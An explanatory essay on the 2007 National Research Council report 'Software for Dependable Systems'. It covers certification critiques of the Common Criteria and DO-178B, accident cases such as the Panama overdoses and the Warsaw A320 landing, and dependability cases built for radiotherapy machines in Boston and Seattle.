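# The dependability case in the 2007 National Research Council report "Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?"

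## Why the committee was convened and what it found wrong with software certification

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) is about how to build dependable software for uses where a failure could kill someone or cause heavy losses, and how to tell whether the software is dependable. A thirteen-member committee chaired by Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it to advise the US government. The committee argued that developers should state which properties their software has, and under what conditions, and should support those claims with evidence that outsiders can check. It called such an argument a dependability case. In the committee's view, following an approved development method did not by itself justify calling software dependable.

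Four federal agencies paid for the study: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. The first two had a direct stake in certification, since the FAA certifies aircraft together with their software and the NSA checks the work of laboratories that evaluate security products. *Software Dependability and More at CSTB*, by the study's director, Lynette Millett, traces the study to discussions with High Confidence Software and Systems, a coordinating group of federal agencies. *Software For Dependable Systems*, by committee member John Rushby (2008), later listed the motives: software was spreading into critical roles, its failures carried growing risks, and certification was known to be expensive but its value was uncertain. The National Research Council therefore asked the committee to find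 out which properties people want certified, how they obtain certification today, and which ways of designing software would make certification easier.

The committee began work in December 2003. Its members included academic computer scientists, a specialist in medical computing, and engineers from Google and Microsoft. It also included Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his work on accidents in complex systems; Scott Wallsten, an economist; and David Woods, a researcher on human error. Another member, Michael DeWalt, had started the international committee that wrote DO-178B, the avionics standard that the report criticises, so the criticism did not come only from outsiders.

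### Process-based and goal-based assurance

The committee based its complaint on the difference between two reasons for trusting software. Under process-based assurance, people trust software because its developer followed prescribed steps, such as holding a set number of reviews, producing particular documents and running a certain kind of test. Under goal-based assurance, they trust it because the developer stated goals and showed that the product meets them. The National Research Council illustrated the second approach with a radiation device. The interested parties first agree that the device must not harm people. The developers then turn this goal into a specific claim, that the radiation will never exceed a certain intensity, and support it with evidence, such as tests of a mechanical interlock on the beam.

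The committee judged the link between process and product too weak for following prescribed steps to count as evidence that software is dependable. A good process generally produces good results in a factory, where it turns out thousands of identical items that inspectors can sample, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice. The committee was harshest about schemes that attach more burdensome procedures to higher "integrity levels" and imply that following those for the top level will ensure less than one failure in a billion hours. It wrote that such claims "have no scientific basis".

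Rushby also complained that standards usually list the evidence a developer must produce but leave out the claim that the evidence should support. An assessor then has trouble telling whether a given set of documents serves its purpose.

The committee acknowledged that none of this was new. Systems safety already usually required a safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Rushby named British air traffic management and British defence among the fields that had adopted goal-based methods. According to Jackson's later article *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, contractors to the UK Ministry of Defence had to supply a "software reliability case" for the delivered system, and an initial one even to bid for the work. US certifiers and buyers had been slower to adopt such methods. The committee knew of few certification regimes, if any, that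 combined explicit claims, evidence for them, and a rigorous argument connecting the two. It proposed making that combination the ordinary basis for judging critical software, and extending it from safety to whatever properties matter in a given system.

### Security: the Common Criteria

The clearest failure the committee found was in security. The Common Criteria are an international scheme under which government-accredited laboratories examine a product's security features and governments then certify it. The scheme has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, and each step up requires more design documentation, more testing and tighter control of the development environment. The top three levels also require formal (mathematically precise) specifications. Excluding smartcards, only 7 of more than 400 evaluated products had reached level 5 or higher.

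In the usual procedure, according to the National Research Council, a vendor hires a specialist contractor to read the source code and any existing documents and then write the documents that the scheme requires. A second team, often from another department of the same contractor, reads those documents and reviews the test results. The vendor can often leave troublesome features out of the "evaluated configuration". Evaluators can therefore pass a product without understanding in any depth how it works.

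The committee's main example was Microsoft's experience. Windows 2000 was evaluated under the Common Criteria at level 4, the highest that commercial vendors usually sought. The evaluation cost many millions of dollars and continued for about three years after the product's release. Windows 2000 still had many security vulnerabilities, both before and after the evaluation ended. When developing its successor, Windows Server 2003, Microsoft added threat modelling and static analysis tools, which look for errors in code without running it. Windows Server 2003 had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities in the field that Windows 2000 had, before it had been evaluated. It passed an evaluation against the same requirements some 18 months later.

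This is one company's account of its own products, and a member of the committee had taken part in the work. It was also not a controlled experiment, since the two systems differed in more than their certificates. But certification cannot have produced the improvement, because the improvement came first. Microsoft attributed it to fewer errors in the code itself, and evaluators did not examine the systems at that level of detail. The committee also cited a comparison of database products in which one that had completed several evaluations had a higher vulnerability rate than one that had completed none.

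The committee thought the scheme focused on the wrong thing. Evaluators looked at the components that implement security features, such as access control, while attackers look for a weakness anywhere in the product. The committee compared this to judging a building's security by inspecting its door locks. It granted that an evaluation could show that a product's security features were complete and consistent, but it found no evidence that certified products had fewer vulnerabilities, which is what most buyers would take a certificate to mean.

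### Avionics: DO-178B and the test-coverage rule

Avionics was a harder case for the committee because certification there had a good reputation. DO-178B, a 1992 revision of guidelines first issued ten years earlier, had become the de facto world standard for software in civilian aircraft. It classifies software by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on what the aircraft can do), and sets stricter criteria for the more severe levels.

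One of those criteria is how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. According to *Detecting Bugs in Safety-Critical Code* in Dr. Dobb's, the riskiest software needs full modified condition/decision coverage (MCDC), the next class needs decision coverage, and the one after that needs statement coverage. For example, suppose a program should open a valve only if the pressure is high *and* a switch is on.

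- For statement coverage, every line must run at least once. One test with high pressure and the switch on is enough.
- For decision coverage, the decision must come out both ways. A second test, with low pressure and the switch off, completes it. A program in which someone had typed "or" instead of "and" would pass both tests.
- For MCDC, the tester must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That forces tests in which only one of the two conditions is true, and those tests expose the mistake.

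Decisions in real software may combine many conditions, and suitable tests become harder to find as the number of conditions grows. In a survey that the committee quoted, 75 percent of respondents called the cost and time of MCDC substantial or nearly prohibitive.

MCDC is also the main difference between Level A and Level B, so if it catches serious defects, Level A software should contain fewer of them. The committee relied on German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001), which used static analysis to study airborne software. According to the committee's summary, the study found no discernible difference in remaining anomalies between systems certified to the two levels, and many of those anomalies were serious and affected safety. The committee inferred that MCDC, at least as the developers of that software had carried it out, did not make them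 significantly more likely to find the serious defects that remained.

A later recollection weakens that inference. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, a former team leader at Lloyd's Register described what appears to be the same analysis. Lloyd's Register examined about half of the Level A and Level B code, and another firm examined the rest. The worst program the team leader analysed had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, and its code did not match its design. By this account, however, most of the software had not been through the full DO-178B verification process. If so, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of MCDC, because much of the Level A code may never have been tested to that criterion.

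The survey is separate evidence, though it records opinions. Of the respondents, 59 percent said MCDC testing rarely revealed errors and 12 percent said it never did. Seventy-six percent acknowledged that approving authorities were inconsistent with one another, which fits the committee's observation that one evaluator might accept a checklist where another would document numerous deficiencies. The evidence available in 2007 left the benefit of this expensive rule unproven, but showing that the rule was useless would need better data than German and Mooney's comparison seems to provide.

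### Failures that start outside the code

Most of the problems that worried the committee would have escaped even a perfect check of the code. The committee cited a study of fatal accidents in which bugs, meaning coding errors that make a program depart from its specification, accounted for only 3 percent of the failures due to software developers' mistakes. Far more came from developers who misunderstood or misrecorded what the system had to do, and a second large group came from poor design for human users. These findings contradict the popular opinion that software fails because of bugs. However, the 3 percent figure rests on a single study, and Rushby's briefing broadens it to "software failures" in general, without the restriction to developers' mistakes or to fatal accidents.

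The committee noted that security is an exception, since attackers overwhelmingly exploit errors in the code. Yet Common Criteria evaluators at the usual commercial levels paid little attention to code, while avionics developers spent heavily on code coverage even though fatal failures seldom began there.

When people focus on bugs, they tend to blame users for other design faults. The committee's example was a series of radiotherapy overdoses at a public hospital in Panama City in 2001. Jackson (2005) explained the case step by step in *dependable software*, a conference talk given midway through the study. Radiotherapists put metal blocks in the path of the beam to shield healthy tissue. Shielding reduces the radiation scattered from nearby tissue, so the beam has to be stronger to compensate. Planning software from Multidata calculated the new settings from blocks that the therapist drew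 on a screen. The software accepted only four blocks, and staff who needed more worked around the limit by drawing several blocks as if they were one. Depending on how they drew the combined shape, the resulting dose was either correct or, with no warning, double what it should have been.

Over several months, 28 patients received overdoses. Investigators expected three-quarters of the 20 still alive at the time to suffer serious or fatal injury. Multidata maintained that its system had calculated the correct dose for the input it was given, and that the hospital's staff should have checked. Three of the hospital's physicists went on trial. The charge was second-degree murder according to Jackson's talk, but criminal negligence according to the committee's report. The committee held that the software had an "egregious design flaw" because it silently accepted invalid data.

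The accident also raises questions about the regulator. Jackson reported that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Multidata in 1993, it found missing documentation, a product shipped with known bugs, and notes of 20 percent overdoses. For many devices, the FDA asked manufacturers to show only that a new product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The committee called the FDA's requirements for that procedure minimal.

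### A good record, and too little data to explain it

Avionics software nevertheless had a good record. It had avoided major loss of life and had remarkably few failures, and many people in the field gave DO-178B the credit. The committee accepted the record but doubted that DO-178B explained it. It thought the cause might be safety culture, in which engineers who know that lives depend on their work pay close attention to detail, distrust their own intuition and welcome criticism. It quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and praised the shuttle's software group for having independent testers who treated the developers as adversaries. Such care can be very expensive. By one estimate, the shuttle's avionics software cost about $1,000 per line.

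This explanation is partly a defence of the standards. The committee acknowledged that demanding rules may weed out weaker engineers and teach an organisation to take safety seriously, even where a particular procedure finds few defects. An engineer at a large US computer company told the committee that because managers had to spend money on safety anyway, they became more open to better practices. A regulator who dropped a laborious rule because it caught no bugs might therefore lose a benefit that the bug counts didn't measure. Rushby was concerned that outsourcing, off-the-shelf components and complacency were changing the industry quickly, and that if safety had depended on culture, a developer could follow every procedure and still lose that safety.

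The committee could not settle the matter, because hardly anyone had collected the necessary data. A software failure leaves no fractured metal for investigators to find, and often only the manufacturer has the expertise to reconstruct it, which creates a conflict of interest. Jackson wrote in a later article that a US agency keeps records of every fatal road accident, around 40,000 a year at the time, but that no agency was responsible for recording deaths due to software. Reporting was poor even where a regulator existed. A 1986 government study of more than a thousand medical device failures found that about 1 percent had been reported to the FDA.

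The committee wrote that this "dearth of evidence" had seriously hampered its work and made some disagreements among its members hard to resolve. It called for a repository of failure data and kept its own advice "largely free of endorsements or criticisms of particular development approaches, tools, or techniques". It still recommended safe programming languages, static analysis and formal methods as likely to make dependable software cheaper to build, but it had too little data to say that any technique was enough to make software dependable.

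## How the report's dependability case works

The National Research Council summarized the requirements for a dependability case as "the three Es": explicit claims, evidence and expertise. Developers need expertise because the committee let them choose their own methods, and they must know current best practice well enough to judge when to depart from it.

Claims must be explicit because hardly anyone can afford to make a system dependable in every respect. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, which draws heavily on the study but includes opinions the committee never approved, gives the example of an online shop. The shop may display advertisements incorrectly or lose items from a shopping cart, but it must never bill the wrong amount. Customers can rely on the shop only for the properties its developers took care to secure, so they need to know which those are. A claim therefore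 has to state a property, how heavily people will depend on it, and what the developer assumes about the environment.

The committee used a rail signal to show how the level of dependence can vary within one device. A railway might tolerate a wrong "stop" every 10,000 hours because it only delays trains, but a wrong "go" only every 100 million hours because it might cause a fatal accident. To illustrate assumptions, the committee described a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. It may work reliably for two aircraft that approach each other at less than the speed of sound, but at twice that speed its alerts would come too late for them to act. It may also fail when a third aircraft is nearby, since steering two aircraft apart can endanger the third.

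A dependability claim needs more than a number. The committee wrote that a demand for "six 9s availability" (99.9999 percent) makes little sense until someone specifies which service must be available and what counts as losing it.

### Requirement, specification and domain assumption

The committee gave "requirement" and "specification" separate meanings, though engineers often use the terms loosely. A requirement is a property wanted in the physical or human world, while a specification describes only what the software does at its interface with that world. At a road junction with traffic lights, the requirement is that cars do not collide. The software can only read sensors and send signals to the lights, so its specification covers only that. Meeting the specification is enough to prevent collisions only if certain domain assumptions hold, namely that the lights change when they receive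 a signal, and that drivers stop at red and do not stop in the middle of the junction.

The developer's argument then has three parts:

1. The specification and the domain assumptions together imply the requirement.
2. Only certain components can affect the property. The committee called this the independence argument.
3. Those components behave as the specification demands. Here the developer shows that the specification is complete and consistent, that the design conforms to it, and that the code matches the design and has no unsafe features such as memory faults. Tests of the components and of the whole system then provide a further check.

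The argument that the code meets its specification concerns software alone, so in principle a developer can make it entirely formal and have a machine check it. The step from specification to requirement usually can't be entirely formal, because it relies on assumptions about the world that no proof can establish, such as that drivers stop at red lights. Domain experts have to confirm these assumptions, sometimes by measuring what happens in operation. The committee counted operators as part of any system that is safe only when they act in a certain way, and it wanted evidence of how likely they are to do so.

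### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. The committee used the accident to show that software can meet its specification while the system fails its requirement. It blamed a rule that made the software disable reverse thrust unless the landing gear on both sides was compressed. Jackson's article gives a different rule, which disabled reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning.

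The committee had the right rule. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the aircraft had three braking systems, each with its own condition:

| Braking system | Condition for it to work |
| --- | --- |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
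| Wheel brakes | Sufficient wheel speed on both main landing gears |

Wheel rotation therefore mattered for the brakes and the spoilers, but not for reverse thrust. Jackson did warn readers that his account was simplified.

Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots flew the approach about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind, and they banked the aircraft to the right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear registered contact nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers began to work only then, and the crew could not override the lockout. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that, which agrees with the 13 seconds after touchdown given in *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*.

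One pilot and one passenger died, and two crew members and 49 passengers were seriously injured, for a total of 51 serious injuries. The National Research Council's figures are wrong because they leave out the passenger's death and count 51 seriously injured passengers in addition to the two crew members.

In the committee's scheme, the reverse-thrust rule breaks down as follows:

- Requirement: the software disables reverse thrust only when the aircraft is airborne.
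- Specification: the software disables reverse thrust unless both shock absorbers are compressed.
- Domain assumption: whenever the shock absorbers are not both compressed, the aircraft is airborne.

The logic is valid, because if the software has disabled reverse thrust, at least one shock absorber is uncompressed, and by the assumption the aircraft must then be in the air. But the assumption was false at Warsaw, where the aircraft was rolling along the runway on one leg. Testing the software against its specification could not have exposed the mistake. The committee thought that developers might have noticed the mistake if they had been required to write the assumption down and defend it.

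But the committee's requirement is less clear-cut than it looks. The wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight during those nine seconds, so developers would have had to decide what "airborne" means. They would also have had to meet a second requirement, that reverse thrust never come on in flight, which was the lockout's purpose. A looser condition for allowing reverse thrust would have made that harder to guarantee.

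The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident mainly to the crew's decisions, including their failure to abandon the landing while they still could, rather than to the software. It treated the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor and asked Airbus to look into an emergency override. Its measurements suggest that the delay mattered a good deal, because the aircraft covered 755 metres between the two contacts and would have needed only about 310 more metres to stop.

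### Keeping the critical part small

Compelling evidence is expensive, and the committee expected that developers could afford it only for components that are small by modern standards. Developers therefore need an independence argument to justify setting aside the rest of the system. This argument is easiest to make when components run on separate processors and share no memory. When components do share memory, the argument depends heavily on the programming language. A program in C can treat any integer as a memory address, so a fault in one module can corrupt the data of an unrelated module. The developer then has to treat every module as relevant, or restrict the programmers to a safer subset of the language and check that they kept to it.

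The remaining components form the trusted base, the small set on which a critical property depends. Developers can apply methods to it that would be impractical for the whole system, such as mathematically proving the code correct. Jackson concluded that the cost of dependability should depend on the number and complexity of the properties a developer wants to assure, rather than on the size of the whole system. His example was Amazon, which apparently kept billing strictly separate from its other software, so its programmers could write complicated, less dependable code for product searches without putting customers' money at risk.

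Jackson's counterexample was the USS *Yorktown*, a US Navy ship that lost its entire control and navigation network after an officer entered a zero into a database. The Navy blamed human error and trained its crews to work around the problem, but Jackson blamed the designer for letting one bad entry disable the ship.

Simplicity often means giving up features. Apple's OS X let administrators change a user's privileges only when that user was logged out, so its developers did not have to work out what should happen when someone loses a privilege while using it. The committee accepted that some systems would have to do less, and that others could not be built to the necessary standard with the technology of the time.

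### Why testing alone falls short

An engineer who finds that a beam holds ten tonnes can infer that it will hold nine. That kind of inference does not work for software, because a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a very similar one. Testers can still estimate how often a program fails by treating it as a black box, but they need a lot of tests.

Suppose a program fails on one input in a thousand. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 99 percent confident that the true failure rate is lower than this, a tester needs enough tests that such a program would have at most a 1 percent chance of passing them all:

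0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

Jackson put the number at about 5,000. His source, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997), discusses software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The reactor's owner offered to show that this software failed on no more than one demand in a thousand, and the parties agreed on a test of 5,000 demands with no failures. The target was fairly modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system without software.

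Failures make the test longer. One failure raises the total from 4,603 demands to 6,636. If that failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the tester needs about 5,600 more demands without another failure, even after the programmers have fixed the fault. Littlewood and Wright reasoned that an early failure suggests the software is of poorer quality, so the repaired version should face a harder test than the original. Jackson wrote that after ten bugs a tester would need closer to 20,000 further tests without failure. The figures in his source are totals that include the tests already run, so he slightly overstates how many remain.

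These figures hold only if the tests are independent and represent the situations that the software will meet in use, and if the tester can tell whether each response was correct. The parties agreed that the reactor owner's simulator could provide representative tests. Even when all three conditions are met, 99 percent confidence leaves a 1 percent chance that the failure rate is worse than one in a thousand, and the test puts no limit on how much worse.

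For a system that runs continuously, the tester counts hours instead of demands. The failure-free time needed for 99 percent confidence is ln(100), or about 4.6, times the average time between failures that the developer wants to claim. Showing that the rail signal meets its limit on wrong "stop" commands would take about 46,000 hours, which a railway could collect in under three weeks by running a hundred signals at once. Showing that it meets its limit on wrong "go" commands would take 460 million hours. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years on a single machine. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that real requirements at this level had prompted their earlier work on the subject.

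Buyers can therefore ask for more dependability than anyone could demonstrate. According to Jackson, the FAA once specified no more than three seconds of downtime a year for a new air-traffic control system, although collecting the data to support such a claim would alone have taken ten years. The agency later relaxed the limit to five minutes and eventually cancelled the project after wasting several billion dollars.

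The committee still held that no software is dependable without extensive testing. It quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who thought tests are most valuable for exposing weaknesses in the developers' methods, concentration and skills. When a module fails many tests, a good team looks for what went wrong in its own work and may discard the module. Testing can therefore improve software by more than the test results alone could prove.

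### What analysis and process add

Analysis can cover cases that nobody has tested. It ranges from careful informal argument to automated code checking to formal proof. For instance, a programmer might state that an account balance never goes below zero, and a tool might then check that this holds however the program runs. Jackson pointed out that one such statement is equivalent to an infinite number of test cases. The committee expected that, for the highest levels of dependability, analysis would usually provide confidence more cheaply than testing.

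But an analysis can be wrong if its assumptions are false. The programmer Jon Bentley published a proof that a standard method for searching a sorted list was correct. Years later Joshua Bloch, a member of the committee, found that the method fails on very large lists, because adding two positions in the list can produce a number too big for the computer to store. Bloch had made the same mistake in Java's standard library. The proof's logic was sound, but it relied on an unstated assumption that numbers would never get that large, which was reasonable when computers had little memory. Testing can catch such mistakes because it runs the real program on a real machine, so the committee wanted both testing and analysis.

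An analysis must also be relevant to the property the developer claims. Airbus used static analysis to show that the flight-control software of two of its aircraft was free of certain low-level errors. For a dependability case, a developer would still have to explain how the absence of those errors helps keep the aircraft safe.

The National Research Council called a disciplined development process essential for preserving the chain of evidence but "not per se evidence of dependability". Developers need procedures and records to show that the software they deliver is the software they analysed and tested. In 2003, officials certified an electronic voting system for an election, but the machines in the voting booths ran a different version of the software, so the evidence for the certified version did not apply to the one that voters used.

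Jackson qualified that position somewhat. He wrote that certifying software on the product alone makes no more sense than certifying it on process alone, because every case has informal parts, and an assessor has to judge whether to believe the organisation that wrote them. The committee likewise wanted assessors to see the developers' qualifications, track record and methods.

The committee said that developers should build the case along with the system, since few could afford to construct one afterwards. It considered the approach practical but offered little support for this, citing four papers and writing that "a few companies" had applied the practices successfully. Jackson's evidence that such methods can lower the overall cost came from one company, Praxis.

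### Review, accountability and later changes

The committee regarded software as "guilty until proven innocent" and put the burden of proof on the developer. Someone else then has to check the proof. As a rule of thumb, the committee wanted reviewing a case to cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to build, though it offered no data on whether real cases achieve this. Jackson compared a good case to a mathematical proof, which is hard to construct but easy to check. He listed three qualities that every case should have:

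- It should be auditable. A certifier who is independent of both developer and customer should be able to evaluate it with a knowledge of software engineering and of the field, but without expert knowledge of the particular system.
- It should be complete. The certifier should not have to fill holes in the argument by intuition. Where developers leave an assumption unproven, they should say so, and make clear who has to see that it holds. A hospital, for example, might have to train its staff to use a device in a certain way.
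- It should be sound. Developers should not claim that code is fully correct because it passed some tests, or assume without good reason that two components will never fail together.

Customers who lack the time or skill to check a case themselves need an assessor free from vendor pressure. The National Research Council noted that independent assessors already did this work for aircraft and European railways. It also wanted developers to show buyers their claims, criteria and evidence, since a company gains little from better software if buyers can't see the difference. But it was reluctant to propose rules forcing companies to reveal proprietary information. It relied instead on buyers to demand the evidence and to distrust any claim that a vendor wouldn't let an independent party evaluate.

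The committee also wanted a contract, certificate or professional licence to name who is accountable for a failure, and thought this should generally be whoever makes the claim of dependability. It held that nobody should consider software dependable if its maker refuses any remedy when a claim proves false. Much commercial software failed this standard because vendors commonly disclaimed liability for defects.

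Security affects every part of a case, because an attacker can break the assumptions it depends on. A developer may have shown that two components cannot interfere with each other, but an intruder may find a way to make them. Attackers also use channels that the designers never considered part of the interface. Some have attacked smartcards by measuring small changes in the power the cards draw. The committee therefore wanted developers to treat security as part of the dependability case, and to reopen the case whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack.

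Developers must also re-examine the case whenever they change the software. Even a small change can affect code the developers didn't edit, either because the edited code interacts with it or because the compiler translates it differently. The committee hoped that most of the original case would still hold after each change, but it wanted developers to check.

A dependability case can fail even when the software stays the same. The committee described an industrial plant's protection system that may fail at most once in every thousand demands. Its designers assume that the plant's ordinary controls will call on it no more than 10 times a year, so a system that just meets its target would fail about once a century. If the plant turns out to call on it 1,000 times a year, the same system would fail about once a year while still meeting its target for each demand. The committee wanted the operator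 to take such a system out of service, or add other protection of known dependability, until someone had reworked the case for the true number of demands or gathered enough new evidence about the system.

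## Dependability cases built for radiotherapy machines, and the objections to the method

Two groups of researchers tried to build dependability cases for working radiotherapy machines, one in Boston and one in Seattle. The Boston machine belongs to the Burr Proton Therapy Center at Massachusetts General Hospital, where Jackson's research group at MIT began working with the developers in 2003. A particle accelerator produces a proton beam, and magnets steer it to one of three treatment rooms. About 250,000 lines of C control the process. Separate hardware can also shut off the beam, so a software fault won't necessarily injure a patient.

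The group first studied the emergency stop button. According to Scientific American's *Dependable Software by Design*, pressing the button runs about 15,000 lines of code rather than operating an electrical switch. The researchers traced that code largely by hand and noted what each module assumed about the others. They arranged the results as a tree, with the emergency stop at the root and the assumptions that could defeat it if false at the leaves. Some of these assumptions were unexpected and led to improvements in the code.

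### The dose-delivery case

Robert Seater's doctoral thesis under Jackson, *Building Dependability Arguments for Software Intensive Systems* (2009), builds a case that the Boston machine delivers the right dose. Seater began with the requirement and moved it towards the software in small steps, each adding an assumption about one part of the system. In the committee's road-junction example, the assumption that drivers obey the lights turns "no collisions" into a requirement on the lights, and the assumption that the lights follow their signals turns that requirement into a specification for the control unit. Seater checked the logic of each step with Alloy, a language for describing designs, with software that searches for situations that violate a stated property. Specialists at the hospital then judged whether the assumptions were true.

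The work took about two person-months, including hospital staff time. Three of the eight weeks were spent on translation tasks that later tools automated. Seater estimated that the machine's other high-priority properties would take about a month each, or around a year in total, which he considered a fraction of the cost of building and testing the system.

He found several assumptions that nothing in the system enforced:

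- Staff could type free-form comments into a patient's record. If a comment happened to contain a database command, the system would execute it, and the command could change prescriptions.
- If the network delivered a message an hour late, the machine might load one patient's dose for the next patient. The network software was proprietary and its supplier no longer supported it, so Seater could not rule this out.
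- Therapists chose the patient's name from a list on a screen and might choose the wrong one. This was Seater's largest concern, and he suggested adding an automatic scan of a barcode on the patient's ID tag.

Seater called these vulnerabilities rather than errors. He thought the database problem was unlikely to cause harm, for instance, because the machine was on a closed network. But he also described the danger of changing a system without knowing what its safety depends on. When the hospital added its third treatment room, the change interfered with the emergency stop button's ability to halt the beam. The hospital had also classified the network as non-critical, although it carried emergency stop commands.

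In Seater's experience, building the argument produced much of the gain in safety, independent of the analysis results. He was less confident about the parts of the case that depended on people. He had no systematic way to tell whether he had found all the ways a therapist might pick the wrong patient, a serious gap because many accidents begin outside the code. He also relied heavily on the lead programmer's knowledge and found it harder to confirm assumptions about the code after that programmer moved away.

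Seater's other case was for Prêt à Voter, a cryptographic voting system. It took only ten working days, partly because the system was much smaller and its designer already had an informal argument for it. The analysis mostly confirmed the design and showed that one proposed secrecy measure was necessary.

### The door case

*A Lightweight Code Analysis and its Role in Evaluation* (Near, Milicevic and colleagues, 2011), which Jackson co-wrote, examines a single property of the Boston machine: if someone opens the treatment room door during treatment, the system inserts a physical block that stops the beam. The paper divides this property into a chain of smaller claims. The door sensor must send a signal, the software must relay it and command the block to move into place, and the block must then move. The claims about the sensor and the block are domain assumptions, and those about the software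 are specifications.

To check the main software link, they wrote a tool that followed the code from the function that handles an open door to the function that inserts the block. At each branch, the tool tried to determine which way the program would go. If it couldn't, but one way led straight to an error, it took the other and listed the condition required for the program to go that way. Otherwise it stopped and prompted the user. It also prompted the user when the program called a function whose source code was missing, and listed the condition that this function must not crash.

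A developer of the machine supplied 12 facts, such as what certain functions do. With these facts, the tool finished in 45 seconds and needed to explore only 1,026 lines of code in 17 files. The researchers did not measure how much time people spent on the case, so the study gives no cost for building it.

The tool listed 20 conditions that someone still had to confirm. Several concerned record-keeping, because the program logged the open door before it stopped the beam. A full disk, or a crash while the program was composing the log entry, could therefore prevent the block from going in. Others concerned a commercial messaging product whose code the researchers did not have, and global variables, which less critical parts of the program could change at any time.

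Near and colleagues found no evidence of bugs, but they recommended stopping the beam before logging the event, using safer functions for handling text, and building a separate communication path for emergencies. These changes would remove assumptions from the case that someone would otherwise have to prove.

The machine's trusted base extended beyond the 1,026 lines, because any code that could change the global variables was also critical. The researchers did not analyze that code in their study, so they did not complete the independence argument for ignoring the rest of the program. Their tool also did not deal with timing, so it could not show that the beam would stop soon enough. They acknowledged that a full case would need further evidence, including extensive testing and experts' evaluation of the domain assumptions.

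### A machine-checked case in Seattle

The University of Washington Medical Center treats tumours with neutrons, using one of three such machines in the United States. The machine had run for about 30 years without a major incident when its engineers began moving to new control software. In *Toward a Dependability Case Language and Workflow for a Radiation Therapy System* (2015), Ernst, Grossman and colleagues proposed building a dependability case for the machine. They called Jackson's approach the right model for safety-critical systems and cited the committee's study. Jackson had not prescribed a form for such cases, and they wanted one precise enough for a computer to check.

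Pernsteiner, Loncaric and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating safety of a radiotherapy machine using system models with pluggable checkers*, reported what they believed was the first machine-checked safety case for a real system. The case addressed the property that the beam turns off during treatment if any machine setting, such as the couch angle, moves outside the prescribed tolerance, unless the operator has overridden the check.

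The case combines a model of the whole machine with separate tools that check its parts:

1. The model, written in Alloy, states what each component does. For example, the control software sends a shut-off message when a sensor reading is out of tolerance, and a relay then cuts the power to the beam.
2. Each statement about a component names the tool that has to confirm it.
3. A central program runs these tools and records which statements they confirmed.
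4. Alloy then searches for a sequence of up to ten events in which the confirmed statements are all true but the beam wrongly stays on.

The researchers use Alloy to check whether the model, S, implies the safety property, P. Alloy looks for a situation in which S is true and P is false. If the case lacks a necessary assumption, Alloy can produce a specific example of what might go wrong. At one stage the researchers had forgotten to state that the network never loses messages, and Alloy produced an example in which a lost message violated the property. A model that contradicts itself allows no behaviour at all, so it satisfies every safety property. To rule this out, the researchers had Alloy confirm that the model allowed ordinary treatments.

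The evidence for the components varied in strength. For the new control software, the researchers wrote a tool that could prove a property for every possible state and input. The wiring of the safety relays existed only as a diagram that a computer could not read, so an expert inspected it and wrote a statement. The central program checked only that the statement was there. The computer checked the logic of the argument, but people had to judge whether the evidence was good enough. The whole case took 2,700 lines of code, and a laptop could check it in less than an hour.

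The project uncovered several problems:

- The new software was supposed to treat 0° and 360° as the same angle for the gantry, the rotating arm that aims the beam. Because of an arithmetic mistake, it treated any two angles equally far from 180° as the same, so a gantry at 200° would pass for one at 160°.
- Some calculations gave the right answer only because of a bug in a software library. If the engineers had installed a corrected version of the library, the beam might have failed to turn off when a setting was out of tolerance.
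- A misspelled name would have kept the operator from learning of certain errors.
- The researchers' own model included a relay that did not exist. They noticed this when they tried to link the relay to evidence.

The hospital's engineers had already found the gantry fault during the software's first production run. They told the researchers only that the bug involved the gantry angle, and the checking tool then produced an example of it. The library problem is better evidence for the method, because the engineers had not known about it and a routine upgrade could have made it dangerous.

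The Boston and Seattle projects show that a small team can build part of a dependability case for a real machine and learn something useful from it, but not that such cases make machines safer. There are only a few of these studies, and the researchers already favoured the method. None had a comparison group, such as a similar team that spent the same time on extra testing or code review. The Seattle machine's long record without a major incident doesn't establish whether dependability cases improve safety either. Its engineers had used careful conventional methods, but Ernst and colleagues regarded the resulting documents, including a 200-page account of the requirements, as a rudimentary dependability case.

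### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is probably the best-known critic of safety cases. She set out her criticisms in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). One of her main objections is confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on a system-safety mailing list, she argued that a prescribed process avoids this bias because developers do not choose what information to give the regulator.

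Prescribed processes do not always remove that choice, however, as vendors showed when they left troublesome features out of Common Criteria evaluations.

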